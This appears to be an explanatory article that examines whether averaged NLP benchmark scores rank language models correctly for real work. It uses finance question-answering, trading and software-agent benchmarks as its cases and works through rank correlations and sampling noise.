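# Why aggregate scores on NLP subtasks can mis-rank language models for practical work

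## How subtask scores become a ranking of models

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to what a user types. People choosing among the many available models usually start from a ranking. Rankings are based mostly on benchmarks, which are standard tests given to different models under roughly the same conditions. Many benchmarks come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and each tends to cover one narrow skill, such as answering questions about a passage or doing arithmetic on the figures in a table. A narrow test like this, with its own items and scoring rule, is a subtask. To get a ranking, someone combines many subtask scores into one aggregate score, usually their arithmetic mean, and sorts the models by it. A bank that picks the top model for its analysts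 is assuming that models with higher aggregate scores would also do the analysts' work better.

### From one question to a rank

*Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* describes a benchmark as one or more datasets, one or more metrics, and a way to aggregate performance. FinQA, for example, is a benchmark that tests arithmetic on company reports. Eleven finance professionals wrote its 8,281 questions (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *FinQA*, 2021). Each item contains a page from a company's earnings report, a question about the page, a short program of arithmetic steps, and the answer those steps produce.

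One FinQA item uses a page from a Garmin annual report. A table on the page lists the average fair value of the stock options granted in 2006 as $20.01. The text below gives the total fair value of the shares that vested that year as $9,413, in the report's units. The original question is about the change in the number of vested shares between 2005 and 2006, which takes two divisions and a subtraction. A version limited to 2006 would be the most common type of FinQA item, which requires finding two figures and dividing one by the other, in this case 9,413 / 20.01, or about 470.4. Of the programs in the dataset, 59.10% have a single step, and division makes up 45.29% of the operations.

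The next step is to apply a metric. Execution accuracy compares the final number with the stored answer and gives one point or none. Program accuracy checks whether the model's steps are mathematically equivalent to the expert's. Chen and colleagues point out that execution accuracy gives credit for right numbers reached by luck, while program accuracy marks some valid alternative methods wrong. If Model A gets 860 of the 1,147 test items right on execution accuracy, its subtask score is 75.0%. An answer that is wrong by a factor of a thousand lowers that score exactly as much as one that is slightly off.

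Valuing the company from the same filing requires a spreadsheet that projects its cash flows and discounts them to the present, plus a memo that recommends a price. This job involves plenty of division too, but the analyst must also find the relevant pages, decide which figures matter, notice when a footnote changes what a figure means, choose a growth rate and defend it, keep the formulas linked, and reach a conclusion that the spreadsheet supports. FinQA, by contrast, supplies the relevant page, and it includes only pages with at most one table and no tables of more than 20 rows. The valuation is an integrated task, a piece of work that needs several skills together and that people judge by its final product or outcome.

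The Garmin item illustrates the difference. Options that vest in 2006 mostly come from grants made in earlier years, at other values, so a careful analyst might decline to divide by the 2006 grant value, a response that would score zero on the test.

Suppose Model A, which scored 75.0 in the earlier example, also scores 88.0 on a reading comprehension test and 80.0 on a test of sentiment in news headlines. Its mean score is (75.0 + 88.0 + 80.0) / 3 = 81.0. If Model B averages 78 and Model C averages 74, Model A ranks first.

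Each rank belongs to a model at a particular setting and in a particular harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions a tester uses to run it. According to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores from 43 at low effort to 57 at maximum effort on the same composite index. That gap is wide enough for other companies' models to rank between the two settings.

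### How the mean became the default

Averaging scores is older than language models. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* traces it to bodies such as SPEC, founded in 1988 to measure computer hardware. SPEC summarised speed over several programs with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers). The organisers of TREC, a long series of document retrieval competitions, averaged scores over many topics because results varied so much between topics.

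The template for language models was *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a suite of nine English tasks. It ranked systems by a macro-average, the plain mean of the nine task scores. Most tasks used accuracy, some added F1 (a measure that balances false alarms against misses), the grammar task used a correlation coefficient on which 0 means uninformed guessing, and the sentence similarity task used two other correlations. Each task's score had the same weight in the mean, although the leaderboard site also showed the scores separately.

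By July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced the benchmark with eight harder tasks. It kept GLUE's equal weights, "lacking a fair criterion" for any others. Equal weighting was therefore an acknowledged stopgap. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE nevertheless became a general marker of progress for the whole NLP community, partly because success on a handful of tasks was framed as suggesting progress towards language understanding itself.

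In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, a large Stanford group, tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, with seven kinds of metric that included accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They reported that models had previously been tested on only 17.9% of those scenarios on average, and that some prominent models had no scenario in common. They were sceptical of a single ranking, because in a broad enough evaluation one model is nearly always better than another in some places and worse in others, and they thought it correct that accuracy alone yields no complete ranking. HELM still ranked the models, using mean win rate rather than average score. As *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) explains, this means comparing each model with the others in every scenario, working out how often it wins, and averaging those win rates over the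 scenarios.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of openly available models, meanwhile used the plain average. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reported that some models moved by as many as 59 places when Hugging Face switched to harder tests. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, according to a post on the site by the user burtenshaw.

### Two composite indices in use in late 2026

Two successors now get much of the attention, and they combine their tests in quite different ways.

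The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, does without the mean. Its starting problem is that models have taken different tests of different difficulty, so that their raw averages are not comparable. The remedy comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core formula:

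expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

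A statistical procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the recorded scores. Overlap in the tests that models took makes it possible to place them on one scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them, with a 90% interval for its uncertainty. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the floor or ceiling provide little information. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the scale uses 41 benchmarks.

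All this assumes that one number can stand for a model's ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, says that one number can't do this cleanly and was chosen for simplicity. The paper's fit, on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, left a pattern in the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on the coding test. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable within its domain, which matters to a buyer who works in that domain.

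The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index keeps the average but assigns weights. Version 5.0.1, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets it out, gives a quarter of the total to each of four categories:

| Category (25% each) | Tests and their share of the index | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | Produce files for simulated business projects; run workflows across office apps; answer from long documents |
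| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% | Change open-source code; carry out tasks on a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% | Carry out scientific tasks on a command line; solve problems with symbolic or numerical answers |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | Recall facts without making them up; answer knowledge and reasoning questions |

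Scores have to be on one scale before they can be averaged. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the chess-style measure that rises with wins in head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor by about 90 Elo points on this test. A lead of that size would add 4.5 points out of 100 to the test score and, at a weight of 15%, roughly 0.7 of a point to the index.

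The last step is to average the category scores. Raschka's gallery of model profiles lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. The mean of these scores is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0.

The Artificial Analysis index also includes AA-Briefcase, an integrated task that gives a model a large pool of source files and up to 500 turns to produce finished documents. GLUE averaged only narrow tests, so an objection to averaging subtasks applies fully to GLUE but only partly to the Artificial Analysis index.

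### Mis-ranking and level gaps

Models A, B and C have subtask averages of 81, 78 and 74. If each wrote a hundred valuation memos and a senior analyst accepted 40 of A's, 35 of B's and 25 of C's, the scores would be much lower but the ranking would be the same. Such a fall in scores from one test to another is a level gap. A buyer who chose A based on its average would still have chosen the best of the three.

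Suppose instead that the analyst accepts 35 of A's memos, 40 of B's and 25 of C's. The total is still 100, so the average fall is the same as before, but the ranking now puts A above B even though B does the work better. Evidence that models "do much worse on realistic tasks" is not enough to establish this mis-ranking, because that requires comparing the models' order on the subtasks with their order on the work itself.

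When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models behind its index in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. The 59-place moves on the Open LLM Leaderboard were a much larger change in order. But the rankings before and after those moves were both based on averages of tests, so the moves alone don't show which ranking, if either, was closer to practical ability.

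A claim of mis-ranking must also name the work, because B may write better valuation memos but worse legal summaries. The difference between the models must also be larger than chance would produce. On a test the size of FinQA, with 1,147 items, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from sampling alone, so a one-point lead means little. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

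With more than a few models, it helps to have one figure for how well two orders agree. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation coefficient:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result runs from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for identical orders. (This form assumes that there are no ties.) Take five invented models:

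| Model | Subtask average | Rank | Memos accepted | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84 | 1 | 41% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Q | 81 | 2 | 38% | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| R | 79 | 3 | 52% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| S | 70 | 4 | 30% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 62 | 5 | 17% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Despite this fairly high correlation, the best model for the job is third on the average, so anyone who bought the top-ranked model bought the wrong one. If P and Q had kept their places and T had climbed to third, the coefficient would also have been 0.7, but the top-ranked model would have been the right one to buy. The coefficient measures overall agreement, not where the rankings disagree. With only five models it is also weak evidence, since a random ordering would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders).

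### Construct validity and criterion validity

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. To examine it, Bean and colleagues distinguish between a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The claim can fail if the task does not represent the phenomenon or if the metric does not capture success at the task. Of the papers in their review, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

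Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test, such as whether a client accepts the memo. (Bean and colleagues list the prediction of future performance separately, as predictive validity, but psychologists often treat it as one kind of criterion validity.) Mis-ranking is a failure of this second kind of validity, and it can occur without a failure of the first. FinQA may be a fair test of finding figures on a page and choosing the right operation, and still be a poor guide to which model writes the better valuation. A test that looks nothing like the job could also order models correctly, if whatever makes a model good at one makes it good at the other. To find out which case applies, someone has to compare the scores with results from the work itself, or from something close to it, because inspecting the test items won't settle the question.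 In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

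## Financial question answering compared with applied financial tasks

ConvFinQA and TAT-QA are similar to FinQA, the benchmark with the Garmin item. ConvFinQA asks a chain of connected questions about a company report, and TAT-QA asks questions about tables and the text around them. In *FINESSE-Bench*, Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues (2026) tested models on all three benchmarks and on eight question sets closer to what finance professionals study and do. The paper's tables give results for the same 31 models on every test, so the models' rankings on the three familiar benchmarks can be compared with their rankings on the other eight sets.

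### What FINESSE-Bench asks

The public group pools 4,303 questions from FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA. The exam-like group has 2,255 questions. Most are modeled on the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, one set is modeled on an exam for chart analysts, and the rest are Russian olympiad problems in economics and financial mathematics. The trading group has 1,738 questions: 544 on options and futures, 413 on technical analysis (predicting prices from charts and past trading) and 781 on basic chart concepts. Larger sets count for more in a group's score, so the questions on basic chart concepts, all multiple-choice, make up 45% of the trading score.

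GPT-5.2 grades each response against the question and a reference answer, giving it one point or none. The reference answer leaves little room for subjective judgment, but GPT-5.2 is also one of the 31 models being evaluated, and it ranks third on both the public and the trading group.

All 31 models score lower on the trading group than on the public group, and all but one score lower on the exam-like group. Lower scores alone could leave the ranking unchanged, but the range of scores also widens, from 79.7%–90.7% on the public group to 43.7%–85.0% on the trading group.

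### Working out the ranks

The table gives the ten best models on the public group, followed by two from further down.

| Model | Public group | Rank | Trading group | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.66% | 1 | 82.45% | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.01% | 2 | 84.98% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.87% | 3 | 84.24% | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 89.19% | 4 | 76.23% | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.80% | 5 | 79.69% | 11 |
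| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.56% | 6 | 84.75% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 88.24% | 7 | 78.54% | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.94% | 8= | 82.79% | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 87.94% | 8= | 78.94% | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.84% | 10 | 83.31% | 4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.85% | 18 | 82.05% | 7 |
| Fin-R1 | 85.69% | 22 | 52.12% | 29 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.80 across all 31 models, but only 0.18 among the ten that score best on the public group.

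The public average is good for ruling out weak models, since GigaChat3-10B and Fino1-8B are the bottom two on both lists. It is much less useful for choosing among the leaders, which is what most buyers want it for. On the trading questions, the public leader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores 2.5 points lower than Kimi K2.5, and MiniMax M2.5, in fourth place, scores almost nine points lower.

The correlation drops to 0.18 partly because the ten models' scores span only 2.8 points on the public group, and correlations shrink when scores are close together. The scores are close because the public tests are saturated. Stanishevskii and colleagues counted the questions that between 10% and 90% of models get right, which separate models best. On TAT-QA, only 12.35% of questions fall in that band, and every model solves 45.74%. Across the three public tests, the band holds about 760 questions, or 18%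 of the total. The trading group has fewer questions overall, but about 930 of them, or 54%, fall in the band.

The exam-like scores suggest that the public ranking is the outlier. Over all 31 models, the exam-like ranking correlates at 0.94 with the trading ranking and at 0.75 with the public one. Within the public top ten, the exam-like and trading rankings still correlate at 0.77. These two newer groups share a judge and a style of question, which may account for some of the agreement, but agreement this strong would be unlikely if the trading ranking were mostly noise.

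### Which reversals are real

With only ten models, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, and dropping MiniMax M2.5 alone would raise the correlation to 0.29. Individual ranks are also uncertain. GLM-4.7 climbs from 18th to 7th, but the models ranked 13th to 19th on the public group are within 0.6 points of each other, roughly one standard error, so it could easily have placed 13th there instead of 18th.

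Chance in the choice of questions is a poor explanation for some of the reversals. MiniMax M2.5 beats GLM-4.7 by 2.3 points on the public group but loses to it by 5.8 on the trading group. Those gaps are about 3.3 and 4.2 standard errors if the questions are treated as independent. Someone who needs answers about options and charts would choose the worse of these two models by relying on the public average.

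Fin-R1, a small model specialised for finance, drops by almost 34 points, one of the largest falls in the study, but loses only seven places because it was already 22nd. Most of the drop is a difference in score level rather than ranking. However, Fin-R1 is level with the general-purpose Llama 4 Maverick on the public group (85.7% against 84.9%, within error) and 22 points behind it on the trading group. A buyer who chose Fin-R1 for trading work because the public scores were equal and it specialised in finance would have got the weaker model, which gets only 29% right on options and futures.

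GPT-5.4 has the strangest results, ranking 5th on the public group, 11th on trading and 22nd on the exam-like group. It answered 73% of the basic analyst questions correctly, compared with 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, which is a large drop for a newer model on introductory multiple-choice questions. The cause could be the reasoning setting or the way it formats answers, in which case its rank reflects the evaluation harness as much as the model.

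The larger limit is that the trading questions do not meet the definition used for integrated tasks. They average about 280 to 370 characters, and answering them does not require a model to build a portfolio, check a data feed or manage a position from the day before. Stanishevskii and colleagues gathered them from public websites and study materials without fully recording where each came from, so some may have been in the models' training data. FINESSE-Bench compares one set of subtasks with another and shows that the order of the top models depends on which subtasks are averaged. This makes it more likely that aggregate scores mis-rank models for real work, but does not demonstrate it.

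### From answering to building a strategy

*QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to applied financial work. It has 660 knowledge questions, 855 quantitative reasoning problems and 60 coding tasks. In each coding task, the model writes a Python program from a description of a trading strategy. The benchmark then runs the program in a backtest, which simulates trading on past data, using daily prices of 15 US shares and funds from 2010 to 2025 and including trading costs. The program counts as executable only if it finishes without errors, fits the required interfaces, uses no future prices and stays within set risk limits. Kang and colleagues compare the return and risk of each executable program with those of an expert's version.

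They tested 13 models. These six, with the experts, show the pattern:

| | Knowledge questions | Reasoning problems | Strategies that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 91.8% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 43.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.9% | 35.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 38.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 52.7% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.5% | 40.5% | 8.3% |

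The other seven models also score zero on the last column. The coding test therefore can't rank the nine of 13 models tied at the bottom, and much of the apparently dramatic result is a difference in score levels rather than in ranking. The rank correlation with the executable rate is about 0.50 for the knowledge questions and 0.56 for the reasoning problems. These correlations are stronger than they look, because with that many ties even a perfectly matching order could reach only about 0.82.

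However, the models' order does change between the question sets and the strategy tasks. Qwen3-14B beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by nine points on the knowledge questions, well outside the margin of error, but Gemini got 39 of its 60 strategies to run and Qwen3-14B got none. Qwen3-30B-A3B is 11th of 13 on knowledge and fourth on strategies. DeepSeek-R1-671B is second on reasoning and tied for last on strategies. The order of the top three on strategies is uncertain because 60 tasks leave wide intervals. These are 52% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini, and 41% to 65% for GPT-5.

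Many of the failures are not about finance. When Kang and colleagues classified the failed programs, the most common fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B's was a mismatch with the framework's interface (38% of its 60 outputs), followed by misuse of the framework's functions (25%). Giving models a template to fill in raised GPT-5's score from 51.7% to 78.3% and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 8.3% to 25.0%, in runs averaged over several attempts. Such help is realistic, since a newly hired analyst would also get the manual. GPT-5 still leads with the template, which suggests that the coding test measures more than familiarity with one piece of software, but the size of its lead depends a good deal on what the tester puts in the prompt.

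The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. Among strategies that ran, Qwen3-30B-A3B's missed the expert's annual return by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for GPT-5, 9.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 for Gemini. Ranking by this error would put Qwen3-30B-A3B first, even though it failed on 55 of 60 tasks. Its average covers only five programs, probably for the easier descriptions.

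Running without errors is a low bar, because a strategy that never trades can still meet it. *QuantCode-Bench* (2026) requires a program to have valid syntax, run, place at least one trade, and carry out the idea in the description, with each requirement depending on the one before it.

In one comparison from QuantEval, however, existing financial tests ranked models within one family well. Kang and colleagues tested several trained versions of a small finance model, DianJin-R1-7B, along with a general model of similar size, on FinanceIQ, FinEval, Finova and QuantEval. The three existing tests put the five models in nearly the same order as QuantEval, even though two of them showed far more progress from training. FinanceIQ scores rose from 62.3% to 77.9%, for example, while QuantEval's knowledge score rose from 50.3% to 52.2%.

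### Twenty-one models in live markets

Profit seems like an obvious measure of which model is best at finance. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model managed a simulated portfolio at live prices in the US stock market, with 15 large stocks plus cash, and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and a contract's price can be read as a probability. At each step the model saw its holdings, recent prices and news, and replied with the percentage of its money to put in each asset. A great advantage of live trading is that no model can have already read about the outcomes.

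Yu and colleagues measured general ability by the models' ratings on LMArena, which come from people voting between two anonymous answers. The Spearman correlation between rating and return was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. They interpret this as a gap between performance on static tests and real-world competence.

That reading is stronger than the data support. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.054 is consistent with a true value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5, and −0.38 is not quite distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. LMArena ratings also measure what people like in a chat and are not averages of subtask scores, so even a solid null result would be only indirect evidence about averages of tests like FinQA.

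The bigger trouble is on the other side of the correlation.

### Why short-run returns are a noisy criterion

All 21 models made money on stocks, between 1.8% and 6.3%. To see how much of that 4.5-point spread could be luck, it helps to work out what equally skilled models would produce. The portfolios had a volatility of about 10% a year. Suppose that any two models' daily returns correlate at 0.9 (an assumed figure, but they were choosing among the same 15 shares). The gap between two equally skilled models then has a standard deviation of

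10% × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) × √(50/252) ≈ 2.0 percentage points

after 50 days, where 252 is the number of trading days in a year. Twenty-one such models would typically finish spread over about five points. At a correlation of 0.95 the spread would be just under four. Either way, luck alone could produce a table much like the one Yu and colleagues published.

Adjusting for risk doesn't rescue the ranking. The Sharpe ratio divides a portfolio's return above the risk-free rate by its volatility. Its standard error, in annual terms, is roughly one over the square root of the number of years, which for 50 days is about 2.2. The stock portfolios' Sharpe ratios ran from 0.60 to 2.64, so the whole field fits inside one standard error. (Comparisons between models are somewhat tighter than that, since they share the market's ups and downs.)

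Repeated runs give a more direct check, but live markets don't allow them because each day happens only once. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed three periods of US market history in 91 runs across six models, showing each headline only after its publication time. When two runs of the same model over the same period differed only in random seed, their final returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In the 2026 period, the average returns of the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart, so one run per model can't reliably rank the models.

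The instability starts in the models' own decisions. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) found that models trading directly made different sequences of trades on identical data, even at the setting meant to make their output repeatable, and often reversed a trade straight after making it. The paper's solution is to have the model write a strategy as code, which then behaves the same way every time. Tests with few questions have a milder version of the problem. In *Backtrader-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.7% in a single run and averaged 64.3% over ten.

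Returns also mix skill with market exposure. If a model keeps most of its money in shares, its results will look good when the market rises and bad when it falls. In Wang's replay of 2022, when the market lost 18.6%, the tiny Llama 3.2 3B lost only 1.6% on average because it hardly bought anything. It finished ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna (−3.7%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (−8.4%). In the rising market of 2026, it finished last because it again bought so little.

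Economists handle this by subtracting the return explained by a portfolio's exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares. The remainder, called alpha, might reflect skill. None of Wang's 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. With a year of daily data, the standard error was about 7.2 percentage points, so detecting a true alpha of three points a year at two standard errors would take (7.2 × 2 / 3)², or about 23 years.

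### When two markets disagree

Every model in LiveTradeBench traded in both markets, so the benchmark can be used to test whether returns measure skill. The models' ranks by return in the two markets correlate at about 0.17.

| Model | Stock return | Rank | Polymarket return | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +6.25% | 1 | −33.69% | 15 |
| GPT-o3 | +6.04% | 2 | −54.84% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | +5.31% | 3 | −23.96% | 12 |
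| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.15% | 4 | +1.63% | 3 |
| Grok-4 | +4.30% | 7 | +7.38% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +3.63% | 10 | +20.54% | 1 |

Suppose that both markets call on the same trading skill and that luck in one is independent of luck in the other. The correlation between them then estimates the reliability of the returns, meaning the share of the differences between models that would show up again in a repeat. Psychologists have a standard formula for what unreliability does:

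observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

With an outcome reliability of 0.17, even a flawless test of trading skill would correlate with returns at only √0.17, or about 0.41. An ordinary test with a decent but imperfect link to skill would land near zero, where the stock result is. The 0.054 therefore can't show that general ability is irrelevant to trading. (The 0.17 is itself a rough estimate from 21 models.)

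Yu and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the stock market rewards patient diversification while Polymarket rewards fast reactions to news. They may be right, but then neither return measures general skill at finance, and anyone claiming that a rating fails to predict "trading ability" has to specify the market. Under either explanation, the disagreement between the two markets' results weakens the claim that one model is the better trader.

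The effects of delayed trading offer evidence that the models' decisions weren't random. If a model's choices respond to current information, acting on them several days late should lower returns. On Polymarket, acting late lowered returns by about two percentage points. On stocks, a two-day delay raised them by 0.03%. This modestly supports the view that models react usefully to news on Polymarket, but gives almost no support for it on stocks. It also doesn't help rank the models, since all 21 could react usefully and equally.

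Another weakness of Polymarket as a benchmark is that the models traded only ten contracts. On 13 October, most models switched their bets on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine from No to Yes after two hopeful headlines, but the price barely moved. When many models make the same bet on the same event, a few outcomes can determine the whole ranking.

Other short contests have the same problem. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on ten models that traded currencies, precious metals and a share index live for six weeks, with results from +9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. The order did not fully match the school's earlier reasoning tests, and the school took this as a sign that static benchmarks are no longer enough. It also warned that six weeks is a snapshot. (The release is not even consistent about the winner, naming Qwen in one place and Kimi K2.5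 in another.)

Assumptions about trading costs and order handling can also reorder a short ranking table. LiveTradeBench deducts no costs, which favors models that trade a lot. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) ranked 11 trading policies in a simulated market under two sets of assumptions about how orders are carried out. It compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1. Tau was 0.24 with two assets and 0.85 with ten, so more independent bets made the ranking much more stable.

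These habits are common in the field. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 75 papers that contain a trading test and found that 51% deducted no costs. The median test covered 12 months. Longer tests usually include years that appear in the models' training data, which distorts the results, so a test is rarely both long and free of this problem. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 2022, without giving it any data, its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements.

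### Is there an order to predict?

A model's return over a whole period is a single observation, but it results from hundreds of decisions, which Wang scored separately. Wang compared each of 9,101 buys and sells with a random share from the same sector on the same day. Runs with no skill would average the 50th percentile, and the models' runs averaged the 54th. Both very good and very bad runs were slightly more common than expected. If the models have no measurable skill at picking shares, there is no true ranking for a benchmark to get wrong, and we should expect even excellent tests to correlate weakly with trading profits.

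*Herculean* (2026) tested 30 combinations of model and agent software on four workflows: trading, hedging, market insights and auditing. Rankings barely agreed across workflows (Kendall's tau ranged from −0.23 to 0.38). The only significant agreement was between market insights and auditing, which have steadier outcomes than trading and hedging. Market luck may have distorted the trading and hedging rankings, although the workflows may also require different skills.

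*AgenticFinBench* (2026) grades answers to 230 real financial requests instead of measuring market returns. Average quality fell from 89.4 on simple look-ups to 79.2 on the most complex tasks. The ranking changed when the grading also penalised claims that were both unsupported by a model's own research and contradicted by outside evidence, and the previous leader lost 7.6 points and dropped to fourth. For a bank that is accountable for what its analysts send out, this change in ranking is probably more informative than 50 days of profits.

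## General benchmarks compared with agent and office work

Trading profits depend too much on luck to be a good measure of a model's ability. Software and office work offer steadier measures, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests or a manager accepts a report.

### Knowledge tests and software repair

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches the model to continue text and produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and, increasingly, to work as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal, such as running commands and reacting to the results. A weakness in the base model is hard to repair later, so developers test base models early, mostly with general tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and EvalPlus (short programming exercises).

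Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) examined in *APTBench* whether these three tests predict agent work. They plotted base models' scores on the tests against their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent must edit the project's code, and its repair counts as working if it passes the project's own tests. All three correlations were weak, with high p-values. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

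A 30-point gap on 500 tasks is more than nine standard errors, so it is real. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point difference is probably not luck either, but its cause, perhaps knowledge of rarer facts or mistakes in the answer key, seems to have little to do with repairing software. The six models nearly tie on MMLU, so this is not a clear case of mis-ranking, but a developer who relied on MMLU might pick the worst of them for coding almost as easily as the best.

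Saturation could account for much of this, as on the public finance tests. A standard formula shows how much a correlation shrinks in a group of models with similar scores:

correlation in the narrow group = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation over the full range of models, and u is the spread of test scores in the narrow group divided by the spread over the full range. If r is 0.8 and u is 0.25, the correlation among the strong models falls to 0.2 / √0.4, or about 0.32.

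Small samples also make the remaining correlation hard to detect. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so a true value of 0.32 would usually go undetected. About one in five such samples would show a negative correlation. A few negative coefficients between general tests and agent tests are therefore weak evidence that better general scores go with worse agent work, and a high p-value doesn't show that the true correlation is zero.

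Another complication is that the general scores come from base models, while the SWE-bench Verified scores come from the finished models that developers built from them. Two companies could start from equally good base models, and one could then train its model much harder on agent tasks. The correlation would then be weak even if MMLU measured the base models perfectly. For someone choosing between base models, that is still a failure of prediction, but buyers compare finished models, and the correlation for those could be quite different.

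Qin and colleagues built a replacement test from successful agent runs. They split each run into single decisions and turned these into multiple-choice or completion questions. In one question type, the model sees the directory structure of a code project and must choose the right installation plan over options that reorder, omit or add steps. In another, it sees the commands so far and must give the next one exactly. The test has 3,727 questions on software and 2,255 on web research.

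They report that scores on these questions track later agent performance more closely than scores on general tests do. Each question is still a subtask, so if they are right, a narrow test can predict agent performance when its questions come from agent work. Some of the closer match is expected, though, because the bug-fixing questions come from SWE-bench Lite, which is drawn from the same collection as SWE-bench Verified.

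### Abstract puzzles and what people prefer

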